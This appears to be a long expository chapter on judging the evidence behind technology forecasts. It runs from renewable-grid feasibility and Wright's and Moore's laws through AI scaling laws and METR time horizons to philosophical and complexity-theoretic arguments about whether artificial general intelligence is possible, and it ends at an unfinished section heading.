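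A low score in the 2017 review shows that a study is incomplete, but the system it describes might still work. Heard and colleagues were nevertheless reasonable to worry about how the parts would behave together. Brown and colleagues listed places that were close to fully renewable, including Paraguay at 99% and Norway at 97%, which rely on hydroelectric dams. Dams can run when there is no wind or sun, and their turbines help to stabilise the grid. Denmark ran for 985 hours in 2017 without any large central power station, but it could trade electricity with its neighbours. These cases are existence proofs for countries with enough water or with neighbours they can trade electricity with, and weaker evidence for others.

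The economist John Quiggin (2017), in a blog post also called *Burden of proof*, thought the review set an impossible standard. He summarised it as saying that unless every detail of a renewable system "can be proved to be workable decades in advance", countries must turn to nuclear power. But the review's abstract requires strong evidence for any low-carbon plan, which would include nuclear ones. Quiggin's complaint is fair in one respect, because the review does not account for the harm of rejecting a workable plan.

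Like the other side, Brown and colleagues asked for more proof of the technology they doubted. They applied their own criteria to nuclear power and calculated that known uranium resources would last ordinary reactors only 13 years if those reactors supplied all the world's electricity. Breeder reactors would use the fuel far more efficiently, but Brown and colleagues put them at readiness levels 3 to 5, depending on the design, and said the burden of proof was on the nuclear industry. This seems harsh, because a Russian breeder reactor has supplied electricity to the grid since 1980, although it has not shown that breeders can compete on cost.

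Later experience has partly supported both sides. A storm blacked out the whole of South Australia in 2016. The state has since installed four synchronous compensators and now gets around 70% of its electricity from wind and sun, but it still uses gas plants and links to other states. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltages on the Spanish grid rose out of control. The equipment to prevent this exists, as Brown and colleagues had argued, but the operators had not used it enough.

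How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. If it adds wind farms and keeps its gas plants, it can stop when problems appear, so simulations and experience with slightly lower shares of wind power may be enough. A government would be wise to run the grid through a dark, windless winter with the last gas plant switched off but ready to start before dismantling it.

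## Extrapolation from measured trends

An extrapolation starts from a technology that already works and uses its record to predict how good it will become. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Anyone who argued in 2013 that solar power would soon be cheap enough to supply a country was relying on this record, because nobody had yet made panels that cheaply. Such a prediction can be false even if every measurement behind it is right, because it goes beyond what anyone has shown.

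### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes became cheaper to build as a factory made more of them. Wright's law, in its general form, is

c = c₁ × x^(−b)

Here x is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the latest one, c₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets how fast the cost falls. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later users made a larger claim when they applied his law to whole industries whose designs keep changing.

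Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Forecasters now use a general version of Moore's law for the cost of many technologies:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

The cost after t years is p(t), and μ is its yearly rate of change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. For solar modules, μ has been about −0.10 since 1980.

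Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by 20%, which makes b about 0.32. Ten doublings then bring the cost down to 0.8¹⁰, or 11% of where it started. If cumulative production doubles every two years, this takes 20 years, and the cost falls by 10.6% a year, just as it would under Moore's law with a suitable μ. If the factories instead stop expanding and make the same number of units every year, cumulative production grows only about eightfold in 20 years, which is three doublings. Wright's law then predicts a cost of 51% of today's, while Moore's law still predicts 11%.

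The difference matters to a government considering subsidies for solar panels. Under Wright's law, buying more panels makes them cheaper sooner, whereas under Moore's law their price would fall just as fast without the subsidy.

Wright's law also doesn't specify what to count as cumulative production. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen by splitting water, compares different assumptions about how much manufacturers learn from other designs and regions. Several defensible assumptions gave materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

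### Testing the laws on old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws for forecasting technology costs on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with cost records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each law to the data before a given date and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

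The two laws nearly tied because production of almost every technology in the sample had grown roughly exponentially, and the laws agree when production grows that way. The test is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to costs if production stalled, or whether a subsidy would help. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and that both laws usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. Averaging their forecasts would therefore remove little of the error.

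How fast should confidence fall as a forecast reaches further ahead? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume that each year's cost changes by the average trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from getting the slope of the trend wrong. A 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes has an error of 20 + 80 = 100 units. With 33 changes, the number available for solar modules, the error is about 32 units.

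Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but they were larger than in its simplest version because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by a similar one. Once they corrected for this, the predicted spread of errors matched the real one well. At the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, but few technologies had records long enough to test this.

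They expected solar module prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. Their formula gives a middle forecast of $0.27 a watt for 2024, with a 95% range from $0.06 to $1.24. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around $0.10 a watt, or less than $0.08 in 2013 dollars, which is far below the middle forecast but within the 95% range.

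The sample is biased in favor of extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They chose which to remove by looking at the complete records, which a forecaster at the start would not have had. Long cost records also exist mainly for products that people kept buying. The results are good evidence about technologies that are already improving, but not about how often new technologies start to improve.

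### Trends against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared the two main ways of forecasting energy costs: asking experts for a range of probable costs, and using statistical models, in this case four based on Wright's or Moore's law. For six technologies, they compared forecasts starting from earlier years with the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges included the observed cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer to it.

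But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six misses share a cause, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence that trends are too cautious. Experts have also overestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

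The experts were also overconfident. In the same team's forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though they had done worse on 2019. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find the same fault, with the true value falling outside the experts' range too often.

### Grading forecasts of whole technologies

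It is easy to score a forecast of cost, but harder to say whether a forecast such as "robots will scout for the army" came true. Several researchers have still tried to grade whole lists of forecasts, including the misses. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of the predictions he collected from Americans of that period had come true or were coming true, and that technical expertise made little difference to their accuracy.

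Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) considers Albright's method reasonable. It had commissioned Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which graded forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, many of them about population or the economy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded forecasts that five authors had made in the 1990s, one of them in a novel.

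| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | A panel judged the innovation good and on time | Under 50% |
| Mullins | 435, of which 128 about technology | The event came within 30% of the forecast period, early or late | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for the year 2020 | A tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

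The scores differ so much partly because the studies define success differently. If someone in 1995 forecast a weapon for 2020 and a country had it ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success, but Mullins would count a failure because the weapon came more than seven and a half years early. Kott and Perconti also replaced hedged statements such as "it is possible, if" with flat predictions. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts for them about two years before 2020, and they did not count technologies that arrived but that no one on their list had forecast. Their figure is best read as the share of fairly sensible suggestions that someone had built, not as the chance that a confident forecast will come true on time.

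Mullins found that 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. This is limited evidence in favour of trends, because the forecasts came from only four documents. All 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and the 80 trend forecasts came from three documents with success rates of 68%, 42% and 20%, the last of which is close to the experts' rate.

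Two of Mullins's other findings are weaker than they sound. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as those for ten years ahead, but the 30% rule gives a 30-year forecast a window 18 years wide and a ten-year forecast a window of six. Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but that calculation could include only the 236 events that had happened. It omits forecasts of events that have not happened yet and may never happen.

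Two of these studies found that forecasts about computing and communication were more accurate than those in other fields, even though the studies used different rules. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, and fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for sensing, computing and communication, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggests that steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing were already visible in 1967. This is plausible, and would mean that forecasters did best where they had a trend to extend.

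### When a trend stops

Intel's fastest processors ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling in speed about every two years. At that rate, a processor in 2024 would have run at nearly 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest on sale ran at about 6. Until the mid-2000s, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage, so a faster chip did not get much hotter. After that, they could lower the voltage only slightly, and higher speeds would have overheated the chip. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so even a closely related trend was a poor guide to whether speeds would keep rising at the same rate.

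A trend can show little sign of slowing until shortly before it ends. Many technologies seem to follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. On the simplest such curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5% lower than at the start, a difference nobody could detect in noisy data. Yet the technology can then improve only by another factor of 20, or a little over four doublings. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time for components on a chip has lengthened from one year to two, which is compatible with an S-curve.

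A trend is good evidence of further progress on the measured quantity for as long as its causes continue. A forecaster who knows the causes can check whether they are still present. Moore's law, for example, continued partly because chip makers believed it would, treated it as a target and planned their investment around it.

### Scaling laws in AI

Developers train a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to predict the next word or fragment of a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, and a lower loss means that it gave higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the model, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted the formula

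L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of text fragments in its training data. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D.

For a model with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion fragments, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes 100 times as much computing power and lowers the loss to about 1.81. This means the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next fragment rises from 14% to 16%.

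Such forecasts can be very accurate over the range that developers have tested. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Extending the curve to its limit is less reliable. The 1.69 in the formula is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, but researchers at Epoch AI got 1.82 when they refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024.

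Buyers care about what a model can do, not its loss, and the formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that one with a loss of 1.94 cannot. A small, steady improvement can produce a sudden change in a useful ability. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61% of the time. Someone who had tested only the weakest system might conclude that the ability was missing, and someone who knew only the loss could not have predicted when it would appear.

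Abilities can also get worse as the loss improves. In one test, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, ignoring whether it paid off. Larger models did worse on this test until GPT-4, which answered almost every question correctly. Extrapolating from the earlier models' scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline, although the forecast of GPT-4's loss was right.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, counts scaling laws and trends in computing power among the inputs with a "genuine predictive signal". Scaling laws do seem to predict a model's loss for a given amount of computing power, but they don't predict whether anyone will pay for it. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models grew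 about 2.4 times a year from 2016. At that rate, a training cost of $100 million would grow to more than $600 billion in ten years. Cheaper chips and better methods could keep performance rising after spending slows, but the forecast would then depend on different causes from those behind the past trend.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tries to measure something closer to useful work. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results:

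P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system works.

A system with a long horizon can still be unreliable on tasks of that length. If β is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

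METR then plots each leading system's horizon against its release date to find how quickly the horizon doubles. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR had earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In the January table, it was about 196 days for the whole series, but only 89 days for systems released since 2024.

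The choice between those two figures shifts the forecast by about a year and a half. Going from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings. At 89 days per doubling, a system would reach that horizon in February 2027, and at 196 days, in July 2028. A trend fitted to a shorter, more recent period reflects a real acceleration sooner, but it is based on fewer systems, and by Farmer and Lafond's formula the effect of an error in the slope then grows quickly with the length of the forecast.

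The next measurement supported the faster trend. Projected from Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon of a leading system in early February 2026 would be about 7 hours at the slower rate and about 9 at the faster. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. One system is weak evidence, and in March METR corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May that the horizon for 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months, which is between METR's two figures.

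By then the systems were close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at "at least 16 hours", and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails about half the time, and few of its tasks are that long. With only five such tasks, a system with a true success rate of 50% would have a 19% chance of passing at least four and a 19% chance of passing at most one. METR also has to estimate how long humans take on some of the longest tasks. In June it said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

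The slower trend might therefore have resumed since March, or progress might have sped up further, and we could not yet tell which from the time horizon. It also covers mainly self-contained software tasks that a computer can score, so even a reliable result would be weak evidence about an ability such as running a laboratory. Longer tasks would make the result reliable, but METR would have to pay for 25 years of skilled work to measure a one-month horizon with 100 month-long tasks and three people timed on each.

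## Theoretical arguments for and against artificial general intelligence

Human brains are the main theoretical evidence that people could build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brains are physical systems that produce general intelligence, so at least one kind of physical system can produce it.

Human brains are an existence proof that a physical system can have general intelligence, and hardly anyone who accepts that brains are physical disputes this. To conclude that AGI is technically feasible, we also need the premise that people can work out how brains produce general intelligence or find another way to build it. The Sun likewise proves that fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, yet nobody has built a fusion power plant, partly because the Sun holds its fuel together with the gravity of its enormous mass. The brain is a more encouraging example. It weighs about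 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not require much matter or energy.

### Copying a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies a further premise of this kind in his "emulation argument":

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
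4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to get roughly the same behaviour. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

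Most of the doubt concerns the second premise. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that our understanding of biological machines keeps improving. The first argument is about what is possible in principle, and the second is an extrapolation from a trend nobody has measured.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate that simulating one neuron takes roughly 1,000 operations a second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so simulating all of them with the realistic model would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, which the fastest supercomputers already exceed. A still more detailed model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, and nobody knows how much detail is enough.

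The missing data are a bigger obstacle. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

Chalmers also answers several philosophers and scientists who deny that a machine could match a mind. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas thought a human could always see that this statement was true. But a human can see this only by knowing the rules are consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for rules as complicated as those a brain might follow.

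The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that people could then build machines that use the same processes. AGI would still be physically possible, but much harder to achieve, because an ordinary computer would not be enough and nobody knows how to build such a machine. John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the question aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Most forecasts of AGI are also about behaviour.

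He thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He also mentioned routes that do not involve copying a brain, including machine learning and artificial evolution, and acknowledged that every route had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

### Deutsch's universal computer

David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that an ordinary computer would be enough for artificial general intelligence. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he relies on the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do, in any level of detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer do what a brain does.

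The argument assumes "enough time and memory", which might be more than anyone will ever have. It also shows that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it. Deutsch agrees with the second point. He wrote in 2012 that AGI research had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence included the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" in its summary of one of his talks.

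Deutsch thinks building an AGI requires a philosophical advance. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and he thinks nobody can program this until they understand it better. In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) extend the argument to chatbots and other systems that learn from data. They quote Deutsch's remark that building an AGI without understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. In their view, machine learning assigns more probability to whatever fits past observations. Popper rejected this as an account of how knowledge grows, so they conclude that such systems cannot produce new explanations.

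Deutsch's conclusion doesn't follow, because how a system learns does not determine what it can do once it has learned. Natural selection involves no understanding and only keeps what has worked, yet it produced people who invent explanations. It is therefore possible to produce intelligence without understanding it. Deutsch could reasonably reply that natural selection had billions of years and engineers do not, but his objection would then be a claim about how long a blind search would take.

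Deutsch also gives a reason for optimism, suggesting that perhaps only a single idea is missing. He believes that humans can create explanations and other apes cannot, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. That difference includes about 35 million single-letter changes in DNA, which would fit in about 9 megabytes. But those changes modify an ape's brain that can already see, remember and plan, so developers without an equivalent of that brain would have to build it too.

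### Could engineers repeat evolution?

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, comparing intelligent animals to the birds, bats and insects that flew before people did.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. The world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total, by a rough estimate based mostly on insects. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year, a computer would have to simulate the equivalent of 10³⁴ neurons in real time. With the simplest neuron model, this takes 10³⁷ operations a second.

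Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS for different models, although the computing requirements they list imply a lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest computer at the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Computing power had been growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would have brought it to only about 10³¹ FLOPS.

Engineers could skip much of what evolution did. They have electricity, so they need not evolve the chemistry that powers cells, and they could select for intelligence alone instead of for disease resistance as well. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and they doubt that the reduction would be large enough. But their estimate applies to one very inefficient method, so it is weak evidence against more efficient ones, such as training a single network on human writing.

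The other version specifies no method. It holds that if blind evolution produced intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem cannot be extremely hard for engineers. This assumes that the same things are hard for evolution and for engineers, which is often false. Engineers make wheels easily, but no animal has evolved them. Evolution produced the mosquito, which finds its own fuel, navigates and reproduces, but no engineer can build a machine of that size that does the same.

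### Why our own existence is weak evidence

The argument also assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities: either most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, which they call Hard Intelligence. Either way, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. That observation is certain under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it favours neither. The evidence is selected, as it is when experts are judged by a list of their famous mistakes, but here nobody can count the missing cases, which are the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

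Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

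| Rule | Odds before you learn the number | Odds after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling | Even | 100 to 1 for heads |
| Self-Sampling with Self-Indication | 100 to 1 for tails | Even |

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so the assumption multiplies the odds against Hard Intelligence by something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. This seems to me a reason to distrust the assumption here, since it settles a biological question almost regardless of the biological evidence. It also implies that if there is any initial chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does.

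### Octopuses and the age of the Earth

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, but other facts about evolution are. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in our own ancestors, so the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is still evidence.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. These cases are good evidence that evolution can turn a simple nervous system into one capable of fairly complex learning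 without extraordinary luck.

They don't show that the rest of the way is easy. Slides by Shulman on the website of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, list three possibilities that fit the evidence:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems.
- The step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's is very hard.
- The wormlike ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

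Eyes illustrate the third possibility, because they have evolved many times but always with light-sensitive proteins and control genes inherited from a common ancestor. The absence of other species with human-level intelligence is not strong evidence for the second possibility, because the first such species may take over the planet and prevent others from evolving.

The timing of intelligence's evolution on Earth provides more evidence, some of it against the argument. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious reason to be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is more likely to be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. So it is probably far longer,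 in which case most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

Carter's reasoning also limits how many unlikely steps there could have been. Robin Hanson compares them to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only from people who succeeded, the hard locks will all seem to have taken about the same time, and the time left at the end will be similar too. With n hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes within a fraction f of its habitable period is

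fⁿ

Intelligent life evolved on Earth after about 80% of the planet's habitable period had passed. If evolving intelligence takes three hard (improbable) steps, 51% of the planets that succeed would do so at least that early. With seven hard steps, 21% would, and with 20, only about 1%. The evolution of intelligence therefore probably did not depend on dozens of hard steps.

Very few of those steps could be recent. If there were seven and the last one produced human intelligence, there is a less than 1% chance that any of the other six occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This fits Deutsch's suggestion that one idea is missing, but a single step can be arbitrarily hard. Overall, Shulman and Bostrom find moderate support for the view that evolution did not need extreme luck. The premise that engineers can match evolution still needs separate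 evidence.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the claim of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They accept that the brain is entirely physical, so they cannot be answered by pointing out that brains exist. Their argument has four steps:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
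2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, which exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium and keeps changing how its parts interact.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce their behaviour.

Faster computers would not help, because the model is missing. In a conversation, for example, each remark can change what the speakers want and what the next remark means, so no collection of past conversations is a fair sample of future ones.

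Landgrebe and Smith formalize this using ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs at one moment, and non-ergodic if these averages differ or the long-run average never settles down. In an example they borrow from the physicist Ole Peters, a gambler's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% with equal probability in each round. The average wealth of all gamblers grows by 5% a round, but the typical gambler loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with a dollar have about $131 on average, while the typical one has half a cent.

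A machine-learning system is trained to make few errors on a sample of data. The usual mathematical guarantee that it will also make few errors on new data assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and the guarantee never applies.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee fails when the distribution changes, but a system can perform well without a guarantee. Non-ergodic processes can also be easy to model. Peters's gamble is one example, and a simpler one is tossing a coin once and writing down that result for ever. Each run is all heads or all tails, while the average over many runs is half heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone can predict it after the first entry. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to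 real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on complexity, and non-ergodicity alone adds little to it.

Building an intelligent system also probably does not require a model of a human one, just as designing aircraft did not require a complete model of a bird. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and a machine might do that work by quite different means. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the machine would still need a model of its surroundings, which are complex too. But they also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If a brain can do this without a complete model of the world, they need to explain why a machine would require one.

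Their reply to Deutsch has a similar weakness. They accept that a computer could simulate a brain given the equations and the starting state, but they say that nobody could measure the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It is weaker against simulating neurons, if that much detail is enough, and it does not apply to methods that don't copy a brain. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. That is true, but people can't either, and the simulation would only have to match the person.

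Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly that the universal approximation theorems do not show that training will find the right settings for a neural network. The theorems prove that a large enough network can represent any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, to any desired accuracy, and some people take this as proof that a network could be intelligent. Similarly, Deutsch's argument does not show how to find his program.

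They concede that simulation is possible in principle, so "mathematically impossible" overstates their argument. Their claim is about technical feasibility, and includes a forecast that learning systems will never stay reliable as conditions keep changing. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because chatbots routinely answer questions that nobody has asked in those exact words. If they mean unfamiliar kinds of problem, experiments can test the prediction. They also criticise benchmarks, but accept that bad benchmarks would not prove AGI impossible.

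### A proof that learning is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they called a formal proof that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on data. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) describes the structure of the proof and then criticises it.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

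P(the choice is human-like) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that are human-like in situation s, and ε is the required margin. If 50 of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeded 6% of the time would pass with a margin of one percentage point. The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, though not too quickly. Ingenia's method also only needs to work with some reasonable probability.

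The argument is powerful because its target is undemanding. If reaching even this target is intractable under ideal conditions, building a convincing imitation of a person in real conditions should be harder still. A problem is intractable if no method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists have shown to be intractable, given standard assumptions. The solver receives example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If a perfect program existed, the method would find one that beat chance, and otherwise it would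 fail. A fast learning method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy argues that the flaw is a mismatch between the examples in the informal argument and those in the proof. The informal argument's examples come from human behaviour, but the proof's can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to be unpredictable, such as a cryptographic code. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on codes, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. So van Rooij and colleagues proved that no fast method can learn everything that a short program could do, which computer scientists have broadly known since the 1980s.

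He shows this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The proof still works, so learning to label the photographs should also be intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no computer can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that this behaviour is hard to learn. Some behaviour is impossible to learn without being a barrier to human-level AI. For example, no program could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but neither could another person. The proof would also have to cover learning systems with helpful built-in assumptions, such as the networks that first did well on ImageNet, which had a structure suited to natural images.

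Guerzhoy calls it an open question whether human behaviour is learnable. Children provide some evidence that it is, because every child learns to behave like a human from a limited number of examples. But children start with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, so their success shows that a good starting point exists but does not show that engineers can find it.

### An ideal agent in place of a rocket

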